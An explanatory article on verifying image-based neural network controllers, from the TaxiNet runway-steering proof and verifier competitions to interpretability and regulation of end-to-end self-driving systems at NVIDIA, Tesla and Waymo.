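In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) studied a small version of the network that steers a Cessna 208B along a runway at 5 metres a second. Their main condition, that the aircraft must stay within 10 metres of the centre line, was easy to state.

The set of inputs was much harder to define. The network receives grey images of only 8×16 pixels, cropped and shrunk from flight simulator pictures, but with 256 brightness levels there are still about 10³⁰⁸ possible images. Nearly all of them are noise, which has no correct steering angle. The proof should cover all images of a runway, but nobody can define that set in terms of pixels, because shadows, skid marks and wet tarmac change many pixels at once in ways that no short formula describes. ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024),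 in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, write that no established method exists for modelling the range of images a real system might meet.

Most researchers therefore use a simpler set of images. They take one photograph, let every pixel change by up to a small amount, and try to prove that the network's answer stays the same. This set covers every adversarial perturbation up to the chosen size, but not the changes that a skid mark or a low sun would make to the photograph.

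### A generator in place of the camera

Katz and colleagues instead trained a generator, a network that produces an image from four numbers. Two of these are the aircraft's distance from the centre line, p, and its heading error, θ. The other two have no fixed meaning, but varying them produces different images for the same position, for example with more or less of a painted dash in view. A second network learned to distinguish generated images from simulated ones, while the generator learned to produce images that the second network would classify as simulated. The training data were 10,000 simulated images from a 200-metre stretch of the runway, with the aircraft up to 11 metres from the centre line and up to 30 degrees off course. Most verification tools at the time could handle only simple networks, so Katz and colleagues then trained a smaller generator to reproduce the first one's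 images.

Feeding the generator's image into the steering network produces a single network with four inputs instead of 128. A set of inputs can now be stated as ranges, such as p between 2.0 and 2.2 metres, θ between 1 and 1.5 degrees, and the two extra numbers between −0.8 and 0.8. Katz and colleagues had trained the generator with the extra numbers between −1 and 1, but narrowed the range because images near the limits often contained artefacts.

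### Bounding an output by hand

The next step is to find the largest and smallest outputs a network can give for a set of inputs. The made-up network below measures the contrast between two pixels, a and b, regardless of which is brighter. Each of its two units applies ReLU, a function that replaces negative values with zero.

```
h1 = max(0, a − b)
h2 = max(0, b − a)
output = h1 + h2
```

Suppose each pixel can have any value from 40 to 60, and the condition is that the output stays below 30. Interval propagation carries a lower and an upper limit through the network one step at a time. The difference a − b lies between 40 − 60 = −20 and 60 − 40 = 20, so h1 lies between 0 and 20. The same is true of h2, so the output lies between 0 and 40, which doesn't prove that it stays below 30.

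The condition is nevertheless true. The output never exceeds 20, because a and b cannot each be brighter than the other. Interval propagation cannot show this because it treats h1 and h2 as unrelated. Its limits always contain the true range but may be too wide. For a smaller set, such as pixels between 45 and 55, it gives an output between 0 and 20, which proves the condition.

Linear bounds keep track of how each unit depends on the pixels. When z lies between −20 and 20, max(0, z) never exceeds z/2 + 10, the straight line that joins its values at the two ends. This gives

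h1 ≤ (a − b)/2 + 10

h2 ≤ (b − a)/2 + 10

and when the two are added, the pixel terms cancel and leave an output of at most 20. The calculation proves the condition for the original set and costs little more than the intervals did.

### Exact search and why its cost grows

Linear bounds are often too wide in larger networks. An exact search instead considers every combination of units that are on (above zero) or off (zero). Within each combination, the network is a linear formula, and standard methods can find its maximum.

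| h1 | h2 | When it happens | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | Off | a > b | a − b, at most 20 |
| Off | On | b > a | b − a, at most 20 |
| Off | Off | a = b | 0 |
| On | On | Never | – |

A unit needs two cases only if its input can be either positive or negative. If a were between 70 and 90 and b between 40 and 60, h1 would always be on and h2 always off, so one case would be enough. But each unit that needs two cases doubles the number of combinations. Twenty such units give about a million combinations, and a hundred give about 10³⁰.

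This growth is probably unavoidable in the worst case. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes test problems that encode logic puzzles in networks with a single hidden layer. The goal of each puzzle is to determine whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list, where a clause might be "A or B or not C". The network can produce a certain output only if the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, and no known algorithm does that.

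Practical tools use a method called branch and bound, which combines the search with bounds that are quick to compute. If the bounds don't settle the question, the tool splits an undecided unit into its two cases, or cuts the range of an input in half, and computes new bounds for each part. It drops any part that the new bounds prove safe, so it often has to check only a tiny fraction of the combinations. Katz and colleagues split the inputs this way until they knew the most extreme steering commands to within 0.0001.

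### From one steering command to a whole journey

Each steering command changes what the camera sees next, so a proof about single images is not enough. The steering angle, φ, depends on the network's estimates of p and θ:

φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ

If the network estimates that the aircraft is 2 metres off the centre line and points 5 degrees away from it, the angle is −1.48 − 2.20 = −3.68 degrees, which turns the aircraft back. Two equations then give the aircraft's next position and heading:

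new p = p + vΔt sin θ

new θ = θ + (v/L)Δt tan φ

Here v is the speed, Δt is the time step and L is the distance between the front and back wheels, which is 5 metres.

Katz and colleagues divided the possible positions and headings into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells, each about 17 centimetres by half a degree. For each cell, they computed the smallest and largest steering angles the combined network could command. For example, in a cell with p from 2.00 to 2.17 metres and θ from 1.0 to 1.5 degrees, the steering angle might range from −2.5 to −1.5 degrees. After one second, p would be between 2.09 and 2.30 metres and θ between −1.5 and 0 degrees. The program marks every cell that overlaps this rectangle as reachable, including some the aircraft could not reach. It may therefore fail to verify that a safe starting point is safe, but it never verifies one from which a generated image could lead the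 aircraft off the runway.

The program first worked backwards from the cells beyond the runway's edges. It proved that the aircraft would stay on the runway from any starting position, provided the heading error was reasonably small. The cells it could not prove safe were near an edge with the aircraft pointing outwards, where there is probably too little time to turn. The program then worked forwards from every position on the runway with a heading error of up to 10 degrees. Within 16 seconds, the set of reachable cells had shrunk to a small region near the centre line, and it stayed there.

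Rounding up to whole cells at every step makes the result more pessimistic than necessary. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) reports a test with cells twice as wide and twice as high. A baseline method could not prove that the aircraft would be safe at 3 seconds, but a method that analysed two steps together could.

### What the proof leaves out

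The proof covers only images the generator can produce, and the camera may take others. To estimate the gap, Katz and colleagues found the generated image closest to each of the 10,000 training images. They measured the distance on a scale where changing one pixel from white to black counts as 1. In the worst case, the two images differed slightly in the angle of the runway's edge line.

The match is good but not exact, so the proof may not cover even the training images. A near match is also weaker evidence than it seems, because small perturbations can change a network's output. According to Katz and colleagues, earlier work on taxiing found sequences of image noise that made a network steer the aircraft off the runway. The proof does not rule out such a failure, because the generator does not produce images with that noise.

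The comparison also used the generator's training images, so it provides no evidence about a real camera, another runway or the rest of this one. Katz and colleagues left other weather and times of day to future work. The equations of motion assume a constant speed and leave out wind and skidding tyres.

Within these limits, the proof is much stronger than a simulation because it holds even if the two extra numbers take their worst values at every step, which no set of trial runs could establish. Researchers still have to show that the generator covers what the camera will see, and they can only do that by testing.

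### What verifiers can prove in 2026

Researchers compare verification tools in an annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports results on 3,373 problems in the main track, each with a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor. It settled 94 per cent of the problems, proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. Vibecheck, which its developers created in two months using the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second, settling 3,108.

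Many of these problems involve small networks or very small sets of inputs. In the 2025 contest, six of the seven tools settled all 60 questions about the steering network with its generator. In another group of problems, a network has to recognise indoor objects while the camera moves slightly. α,β-CROWN proved 94 of these 100 cases in 2025, but the permitted movements were as small as a hundredth of a millimetre, far less than the shaking of a camera on the wing of a taxiing aircraft.

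Network size is not the only obstacle to proving properties. In 2025, α,β-CROWN settled all 18 problems about an ImageNet network with 138 million parameters, although some let only a few pixels change. It settled only 125 of 200 problems about two deliberately small vision transformers, where every pixel could change by one brightness level. Sometimes the condition to be proved is false, and for networks that recognise traffic signs, the same tool found counterexamples in 43 of 45 cases and proved none.

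The table shows how much researchers can prove about networks trained to make proofs easier. The proved accuracy is the share of pictures that a network provably classifies correctly under every permitted change. Tiny ImageNet is a smaller collection with 200 categories.

| Pictures and network | Permitted change to each pixel (levels out of 255) | Ordinary accuracy | Proved accuracy | Undecided after 1,000 seconds |
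|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 2 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, wide | 2 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 8 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| Tiny ImageNet, standard | 1 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

The wide network was more accurate than the standard one on ordinary pictures, but α,β-CROWN ran out of time on more than twice as many of them. The wide network may be just as robust, since its true figure could be as high as 74.6 per cent, the 60.3 per cent proved robust plus the 14.3 per cent that timed out. Accuracy is also much lower when robustness has to be proved. For changes of up to 8 levels, Bunzel's most robust CIFAR-10 model scored about twice the 35.5 per cent in the table, but it was tested only against known attacks.

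Verifiers can also be wrong. The 2025 contest included 50 problems with deliberately hidden counterexamples, and two tools reported a total of 30 false proofs. In 2026, α,β-CROWN had one incorrect result and another leading tool, NeuralSAT, had 94. Rounding causes some disagreements, because many methods assume exact arithmetic, but computers round each result and may round differently. Ladner and colleagues' long-term goal is for tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

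### Randomised smoothing

For large ImageNet networks, researchers often use randomized smoothing, which relies only on the network's outputs, not its internals. Jeremy Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) analysed it in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. A program adds different random noise to many copies of a picture, and the network classifies each copy. The most common class becomes the output of a new, "smoothed" classifier.

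The guarantee concerns the total size of a perturbation, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the noise has a standard deviation of σ and the most common answer has a probability of at least p, above one half, no perturbation smaller than

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the smoothed classifier's answer. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.98) is about 2.05, so with σ = 0.25 and p = 0.98, R is about 0.51.

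The formula holds because a perturbation shifts the cloud of noisy copies, and the old and new clouds overlap. In the worst case, the network's answer changes at a flat boundary perpendicular to the shift. If 98 per cent of the copies are on one side, the boundary is 2.05 standard deviations from the centre of the cloud, and the shift must be at least that large to reduce that share to half.

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a deep network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated a lower limit from 100,000 noisy copies of each picture. The guarantee therefore has a chance of being wrong, which they set at 0.1 per cent. On ImageNet, the smoothed classifier gave a correct answer guaranteed against any perturbation smaller than 0.5 for 49 per cent of the test pictures. For perturbations up to 3, the figure fell to 12 per cent. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial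 Robustness for Free!*, raised the figure for 0.5 to 71 per cent by using an image generator to remove the noise from each copy before classifying it.

A perturbation of 0.5 is small. An ImageNet picture of 224×224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, and if they all change equally, each changes by at most 0.5/√150,528 = 0.0013, about a third of a brightness level. Moving a detailed photograph sideways by one pixel usually changes it far more.

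### Networks that ignore shifts or rotations by design

Designers can also choose an architecture that guarantees a property for every image, whatever weights training produces. For example, a convolution applies the same filter at every position, so if an object moves one pixel to the right, its filter responses move one pixel to the right. This is called equivariance. If the last step averages the responses over all positions, the shift doesn't change the average, so the network is invariant to shifts.

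Ordinary convolutional networks lose this guarantee, partly because they keep only some positions between layers to reduce computation. The example shows one row of filter responses before and after the image moves by one pixel.

```
                    responses       1st, 3rd and 5th only
original            0 0 1 0 0 0     0 1 0
moved by one pixel  0 0 0 1 0 0     0 0 0
```

In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2018) showed that moving an object by a few pixels could drastically change the output of widely used ImageNet networks. Training on shifted copies did not solve the problem, because the networks learned to ignore shifts only in pictures similar to those they were trained on. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2019) found in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* that small rotations and shifts were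 enough to cause many errors.

In *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks*, Chaman and Dokmanić (2021) restored the guarantee. Their network compares the odd positions with the even ones and keeps the set with the stronger responses. In the example, it keeps the odd positions before the move and the even ones after it, so the result is 0 1 0 both times. The guarantee is exact only if the pixels that leave one side of the picture reappear on the other, which doesn't happen when a camera turns, because new scenery comes into view.

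In *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, Taco Cohen and Welling (2016) handled rotations by applying every filter in four orientations, 90 degrees apart. When the image turns by 90 degrees, the four sets of responses turn and swap places, so their combined maximum or average stays the same. On a standard set of rotated handwritten digits, the network's error was 2.3 per cent, compared with 5.0 per cent for an ordinary network of similar size. The guarantee does not hold exactly for a turn of 10 degrees, because the image's contents then fall between pixels.

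A guarantee built into a network's architecture requires no search and covers images that nobody has listed, but the designer must know which changes to the image should not affect the output. A network that ignored all shifts and rotations would be useless for taxiing, because it needs the line's position and tilt in the image to detect that the aircraft is off course.

### Comparison with designed pipelines

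HOG's invariance to added brightness is a guarantee of the same kind, and it covers a much larger set of images than the small changes to one photograph that most verifiers consider. But it doesn't show that the detector's answer is correct. Proofs about small changes don't either, and they rely on a person's label for the original photograph. Nobody proved that a HOG detector recognises pedestrians correctly, because nobody can write "contains a pedestrian" as a condition on pixels.

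Correct steering can be proved if one assumes an exact geometric relation between the aircraft's position and the image. Katz and colleagues mention earlier proofs of this kind, but point out that real scenes often have no such relation. A proof for a hand-designed line finder would face the same problem. It might assume that the paint is always at least 50 levels brighter than the tarmac and that nothing else is, which fails as soon as the sun reflects off a puddle. A pilot could at least read that assumption and object to it, whereas the assumption in the TaxiNet proof is stored in the weights of the generator.

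### What aviation regulators ask for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing rules for systems that learn from data. In a discussion paper on its approach to AI, EASA asks for evidence that a system performs its intended function safely and reliably within its declared operational domain, the conditions its maker designed it for. The evidence includes written requirements, verification and validation, robustness testing, and performance monitoring. Developers must also control how they collect, select and label their data, and ensure that the data are representative.

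A declared domain might specify daylight, dry tarmac and a list of airports. It need not define those conditions in pixels, so developers still have to show that their images represent them. Katz and colleagues' generator raises the same problem, since its images can differ from a real camera's. A proof about small perturbations could support the case for robustness, but it could not replace evidence that the images are representative.

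EASA published its first formal proposal for regulating artificial intelligence in aviation in November 2025. It covers supervised and unsupervised learning in systems that assist people (Level 1) or work with them (Level 2) (Aviación al Día, *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation*, 2025). Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that the public comment period ended in March 2026 and that EASA had not yet published its responses in September. EASA plans a second proposal that would apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

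A network that steered an aircraft with no pilot supervising it would probably belong to Level 3 (advanced automation), which the first proposal does not cover. EASA added this level to its guidance in June 2026, in a new issue of its concept paper on AI, and noted that the user of such a system might be at a remote location or not present.

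## Finding the road by lane markings and driving end to end

A lane-keeping program, like one that keeps an aircraft near the centre line of a runway, turns a camera image into a steering angle. Classical programs compute the angle in a series of hand-written steps, and an engineer can inspect the result of each. Some newer cars use one network from the cameras to the controls, so their developers need other ways to test the system and explain its mistakes.

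### A lane finder in five steps

A typical classical program starts with a colour threshold. To find white paint, it might keep only pixels whose red, green and blue values all exceed 200. It also ignores everything outside a region in front of the car.

The Canny edge detector, which John Canny published in 1986, then finds the borders of the paint. It blurs the image and measures brightness changes, much as the Sobel filter does, but keeps only the strongest pixel across each edge, which leaves a thin line. It also uses two thresholds. Pixels above the higher one count as edges, and pixels between the two count only if they connect to those edges. With thresholds of 50 and 150, the detector keeps a worn line with strengths of 180, 90 and 70 but discards an isolated speck of 90.

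The Hough transform finds straight lines among the edge pixels by a vote. It describes a line by two numbers, ρ and θ:

ρ = x cos θ + y sin θ

Here x and y are a pixel's distances from the left and top of the image, ρ is the shortest distance from the top left corner to the line, and θ is the angle of that shortest path. Many lines pass through each pixel, so it votes for one value of ρ at every angle. The table shows the votes of four pixels at four angles, with ρ rounded to the nearest whole number.

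| Edge pixel (x, y) | 0° | 45° | 90° | 135° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 8) | 2 | **7** | 8 | 4 |
| (5, 5) | 5 | **7** | 5 | 0 |
| (8, 2) | 8 | **7** | 2 | −4 |
| (9, 9) | 9 | 13 | 9 | 0 |

The first three pixels lie on a lane marking that leans to the right as it recedes. They all vote for ρ = 7 at 45 degrees, so this line wins with three votes. The stray pixel at (9, 9) votes for the same line as only one other pixel, at 135 degrees. The pixels on a line need not touch, so the method also works for dashed markings.

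Because roads bend, the program next collects the edge pixels near each winning line, converts their positions to metres on the ground and fits a curve to them. Suppose the two curves are

left marking: x = −1.6 + 0.005d²

right marking: x = 2.0 + 0.005d²

where x is now the distance to the right of the car and d the distance ahead. The centre of the lane is the average, x = 0.2 + 0.005d², which is 0.7 metres to the right at a point 10 metres ahead.

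A common steering rule, pure pursuit, follows the circular arc through that point. The arc's curvature is 2x/(x² + d²) = 1.4/100.49, or about 0.014 per metre, so its radius is about 72 metres. To follow it, a car with 2.8 metres between its axles must turn its front wheels about 2.2 degrees to the right.

### Tracing a wrong turn to one step

Suppose the car drifts to the right on a straight road. An engineer can work backwards through the recorded results to find the cause. The steering angle was correct for a lane centre one metre to the right of the car, and that centre was correctly averaged from markings detected at −1.8 and 3.8 metres. The edge image shows a kerb at 3.8 metres and nothing at 1.8, where the real marking is. That marking is missing from the colour mask because a shadow had reduced the paint's brightness from 210 to 105, below the threshold, while the pale kerb was in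 full sun. The other four steps worked as designed on the faulty output of the first.

The fault is harder to repair than to find. A threshold of 100 would detect the paint again, but it would also let through sunlit tarmac, which has a brightness of 110. The engineer could instead reject any lane wider than 4.5 metres, since this one appeared to be 5.6 metres wide. The program would then discard the kerb but still fail to locate the marking.

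On some roads, no setting works. In *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments*, Bojarski, Chen and colleagues (2020) show a highway bridge in New Jersey where a hand-written program could follow the road. They expect it would fail 50 metres further on, where the surface has been patched repeatedly. The edges of patches can be as straight and sharp as the edges of paint, so they can get more votes in the Hough transform than the lane markings do. Another of their photographs shows a road where snow hides the paint completely. They did not report testing a classical program on either road, but their judgement is plausible.

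### Networks for perception and rules for driving

A complete driving system also has to handle traffic. Wörmann and colleagues divide the task into perception, interpretation of the situation, planning and control. In the modular systems that *Arguing Machines* (2017) describes, deep learning performs only the first interpretation of the scene. A network might detect a car 20 metres ahead, moving at 8 metres a second with its indicator on, and hand-written code would determine whether to brake. Tesla once used such separate modules and rules, according to Fortune (2025).

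Engineers can check the network's report against labelled images. They can also test the planner without images by giving it made-up reports. If the car hits a pedestrian, they can tell from the log whether the pedestrian was missing from the report or the planner responded badly to a correct one.

### NVIDIA's network from camera to steering

The idea of learning the whole task is older than modern deep learning. In 1989, Dean Pomerleau's ALVINN steered a vehicle using a network with only 30 hidden units. DAVE, a model car of the early 2000s, learned from recordings of a person steering it by remote control. It crashed about every 20 metres in complex surroundings and tended to drive towards the sun when it was low.

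Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues at the chip maker NVIDIA applied the idea to public roads in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (2016). They wanted to avoid choosing features such as lane markings and writing "if, then, else" rules about them. Their convolutional network had about 250,000 parameters and learned from 72 hours of human driving. For each image, it was trained to output 1/r, where r is the radius of the driver's turn. They used 1/r because it is zero on a straight road, where r would be infinite.

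A careful driver rarely provides examples of recovering from a mistake, so the NVIDIA team added images from two side cameras and software-warped images that looked as if the car had drifted or turned. They labeled each added image with a steering command that would bring the car back on course within two seconds.

On a typical drive in New Jersey, the network steered about 98 per cent of the time, not counting lane changes and turns between roads. If each human takeover lasted six seconds, as the team assumed in its simulator, that would mean one takeover every five minutes. The car also drove 10 miles on a multi-lane highway with no human takeovers.

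The network's first two layers clearly outlined an unpaved road, although nobody had labelled the road's edges. For a picture of a forest, their activations were mostly noise. This suggests that the network had learned to find road edges from steering alone. However, a plain edge filter can also outline a road, and the activations don't show that the network used the outline to steer.

Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017) provided better evidence in *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers*. They combined the activations of all the convolutional layers into a heatmap. It highlighted lane lines where there were any, the bases of parked cars on a street without lines, and the edge of the grass on a country road. In 200 images, they shifted only the highlighted regions sideways. The steering changed almost as much as when they shifted the whole image,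 and much more than when they shifted only the rest of it.

The experiment resembles the one with the copyright tag on the horse pictures, but it was less precise because the researchers had widened the highlighted regions by 30 pixels, so some of the surroundings moved too. The test shows where the network gets its information, but it doesn't show how the network turns a row of parked cars into a steering angle.

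### Why NVIDIA brought lane labels back

By 2020, NVIDIA's network, now called PilotNet, had two human-designed interfaces, although it was built to avoid them. The first was a path of 100 points, one metre apart, for a separate controller to follow. This replaced the steering angle, because the same angle takes different cars along different paths and gives little information about where the car is meant to go next. The second was a set of lane boundaries that other companies could use to plan their own paths.

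Lane labels also returned to the training data after a network learned a shortcut. In 2019, new versions of the network scored increasingly well in NVIDIA's simulator but became less stable on the road. The simulator warped real video to simulate other viewpoints, which bent lampposts and other upright objects. The network had learned to use these distortions, which also appeared in its training images, to infer the human driver's position. The team got its first hint when networks trained only to stay in lane made perfect lane changes in the simulator.

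To measure how much a network copied the driver's position in the lane, Bojarski and colleagues recorded the same highway twice, once with the driver near the left edge of the lane and once near the right. They then simulated the network driving on each recording. A good network should stay in the centre both times. If the driver is one metre off centre and the network drives half a metre off centre on the same side, it scores 50 per cent. Networks that learned from the drivers' paths often scored above 50 per cent. When people marked the lane edges and the networks learned to follow the centre, the score fell below 5 per cent and the cars drove well on the road.

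The best version drove about 500 kilometres on highways between takeovers, compared with about 10 for early versions. The team found and fixed the fault without any intermediate outputs, but only after the cars had started to drive worse.

### What Tesla and Waymo keep between camera and controls

Tesla went further than NVIDIA by replacing its own planning code. The release notes for version 12 of Full Self-Driving, Tesla's driver assistance software, describe a single network for city streets "replacing over 300k lines of explicit C++ code", as quoted by Electrek. Highway driving followed at the end of September 2024, according to Fortune (2025).

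Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI team, explained the change in a talk, *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (2025). The network can still output predictions of objects, road boundaries, traffic lights and the space around the car, as well as text answers to questions. Tesla uses these outputs for training and debugging, but he said only the control actions matter in the car.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, also trains its system end to end but keeps more structure. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the parts of its model pass each other learned lists of numbers along with named objects, their attributes and elements of the road layout. A separate layer checks the path the model generates. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) adds that this layer uses AI and applies fixed limits from physics and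 traffic law.

| System | Intermediate outputs a person can read | Their role in driving |
|---|---|---|
| Classical lane finder | Colour mask, edges, lines, fitted curves | Each step depends on the one before |
| NVIDIA, 2016 | None | – |
| NVIDIA, 2020 | Planned path, lane boundaries | A separate controller follows the path |
| Tesla, 2025 | Objects, lights, road boundaries, occupied space | Help with training and debugging |
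| Waymo, 2025–2026 | Objects, attributes, road layout, planned path | Support a separate check of the path |

Tesla's and Waymo's self-driving systems differ less than the companies' public statements suggest. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* quotes Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov, who points out that a system can have modules and still be trained end to end. The article also notes that Wayve, a London company known for its single-network approach, shows a "safety expert sub-system" in its own diagram but gives few details about it.

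### What disappears with the interfaces

Tesla's readable outputs resemble the bird attributes that one of Koh's networks predicted alongside the species. If an engineer changed a green light to red in those outputs, the car would still drive the same way.

Separate tests become less informative for the same reason. An engineer can measure how often Tesla's network reports traffic lights correctly, but a perfect score would not show that the car stops for them. Elluswamy acknowledged that the old modular system was much easier to debug. His team now replays old failures in a learned simulator, which generates new video as the car takes a different path. These replays can show whether a new version avoids an old mistake, but not which part of the network caused the mistake.

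A single network that drives end to end also has no written rules. In a modular planner, an engineer could write a rule that the car must stop at a red light, and prove that the code followed it whenever the perception module detected one. With a single network, training can only make the car more likely to stop.

Waymo's checking layer restores some of these rules. For example, a car travelling at 15 metres a second that can brake at 6 metres per second squared needs 15²/(2 × 6), or about 19 metres, to stop. A check could reject any path that brings the car within 10 metres of a stopped lorry at that speed, whatever the network's reason for choosing it. Waymo says its named objects make this validation possible, so the check could miss a lorry that isn't on the list unless the layer has another source of information.

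### The case against interfaces

Elluswamy argues that the interface between perception and planning loses information. Suppose a detector estimates a 40 per cent chance that a shape behind a parked van is a child. If it reports only objects above 50 per cent, the planner receives no report of the shape, although a careful driver would slow down. Engineers can pass the estimate to the planner, but then they have to write rules for every level of uncertainty. Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, similarly told Understanding AI that no list of variables is sufficient for good driving.

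Rules also fail in rare scenes. One of Elluswamy's videos shows a car crossing into an empty oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle. A rule-based planner needs a penalty for entering that lane and another for driving through water, and it is hard to choose numbers that work on every road. Tesla's network learns such trade-offs from human drivers, so nobody has to choose the numbers, but the data also includes the drivers' bad habits unless Tesla filters them out.

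There is little evidence on which design drives better. NVIDIA's 500-kilometre figure came from a system with one camera and no maps, radar or lidar (a sensor that measures distance with lasers), and its researchers warn against comparing it directly with most other published results. Fortune reports figures from a website that tracks Tesla's software, in which versions with hand-written highway code went fewer highway miles between takeovers than later versions. This may suggest that the learned design drives better, but other parts of the software also changed.

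By contrast, Waymo's head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that the company had tried pure end-to-end systems and that they did not meet its safety standard at its scale of operation. He gave no figures, and Axios notes that the industry standards Waymo wants favour companies with long records like Waymo's.

Over more than 170 million driverless miles up to December 2025, Waymo's cars had 82 to 92 per cent fewer crashes than average human drivers in the same cities, depending on the type of crash, according to Tsui's *ML at Waymo* (2026). The cars also have lidar, radar and detailed maps, so the figures don't show how much the intermediate outputs contributed to the lower crash rate.

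### Finding and removing faulty concepts

In *Driving the Wrong Way*, Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) tried to recover readable parts from end-to-end driving networks after training. They worked mainly with GTRS, a network that proposes many paths and chooses the one with the best predicted score. It has separate outputs, called heads, for collisions, traffic lights, staying on the road, progress and other aspects of driving.

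They inserted a sparse autoencoder just before these heads, where the network holds one list of numbers for each possible path. All the information the heads use has to pass through this point. They tested 12 versions and chose one with a dictionary of 256 entries, of which 64 are active at a time. It reproduced more than 99 per cent of the variation in the activations.

To name the entries, Motzkus and Bernhard looked at the scenes that activated each one most, grouped entries that were active together, and made heatmaps. Several entries responded to a car ahead, and one responded to yellow markings at left turns. In a second network, iPAD, removing the rear camera changed no entry's activation, so the network had apparently learned to ignore that camera.

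The researchers then connected the entries to the heads. They first estimated each entry's effect on a head's score by multiplying the entry's difference from its average activation by the gradient of the score. If an entry's activation is 3, its average is 1 and the gradient is −0.1, the estimate is (3 − 1) × −0.1 = −0.2. For the most promising entries, they then set the activation to its average and measured how much the score changed. They kept only the links whose effect exceeded a chosen fraction of the largest effect.

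The entries for a car ahead affected every output head. They had a much stronger effect on the collision scores for paths that would hit the car, as they should. But entry 58 also affected the traffic-light score. Cars often queue at lights, so the network had apparently learned to treat a car close ahead as a sign of a traffic light. A test of the traffic-light score on ordinary roads could easily miss this shortcut.

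Finally, they looked for entries to remove. Entry 177 had a negative influence on several heads, and entries 59 and 71 were closely correlated with it. They set all three to zero in every scene and evaluated the chosen paths on NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded drives. Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Measure | Autoencoder unchanged | Three entries removed |
|---|---|---|
| Combined score | 0.496 | 0.593 |
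| No at-fault collisions | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Safe time to collision | 0.900 | 0.967 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Correct driving direction | 0.894 | 0.965 |
| Traffic lights | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |

The edited version also beat the original network, which had no autoencoder and a combined score of 0.524. The edit required no retraining. The car made less progress because the edited network's paths were more cautious.

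The improvement is large, but the study does not show that the three entries represented a faulty concept. Motzkus and Bernhard do not label the entries, so readers cannot tell what the network stopped using. They also report no comparison with removing three random entries, or with giving progress less weight when choosing a path, which might make the car similarly cautious. Such comparisons matter because inserting an autoencoder can itself change the driving. One version with 1,024 entries raised the combined score to 0.552 with nothing removed.

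The study also does not describe a separate set of scenes for confirming the choice of entries. The edit hardly changed the traffic-light score and did not remove entry 58, so the shortcut identified in the study remained. The study shows that editing a driving network can improve its measured behaviour, but this edit was more like adjusting a setting without knowing what it controls than correcting a known mistake.

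### What investigators and regulators ask

In October 2025, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into 2.88 million Teslas with Full Self-Driving. It was reviewing 58 reports of traffic violations, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people, according to Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026). In six of the crashes, cars had entered junctions on a red light and hit other vehicles. NHTSA also planned to examine how the software behaves at railway crossings. The agency can seek a recall if it finds an unreasonable safety risk.

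NHTSA can judge whether a car ran a red light without knowing how its software works. In July 2026, it used similar grounds to close a four-year-old inquiry into unexpected braking by 695,000 Teslas. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) attributes the closure to a low demonstrated hazard.

Finding the cause is harder. Some owners complained that the software had misread a traffic light, and others that it had not stopped fully at a red one. In a modular system, these would probably be separate faults in perception and planning, and engineers could tell from the log which had occurred. Tesla's engineers could have the network output the colour of the light in the recorded video. If the output was "red", they would know that the information was available, but not why the car had kept going.

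Investigators also have to establish whether the software or the driver was in control. Since 2016, NHTSA has opened nearly 50 special investigations into Tesla crashes involving driver assistance (The Straits Times, *Tesla crash under investigation in US*, 2026). One concerns a Model 3 that struck a house in Katy, Texas, in June 2026 and killed a 76-year-old woman. In July, National Transportation Safety Board investigators found that the driver in a fatal crash had overridden Tesla's Full Self-Driving system (Campbell, *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*, 2026). A car can record an override regardless of the kind of software it uses. If the software had been in control, the investigators would also have had to find out why it drove as it did.
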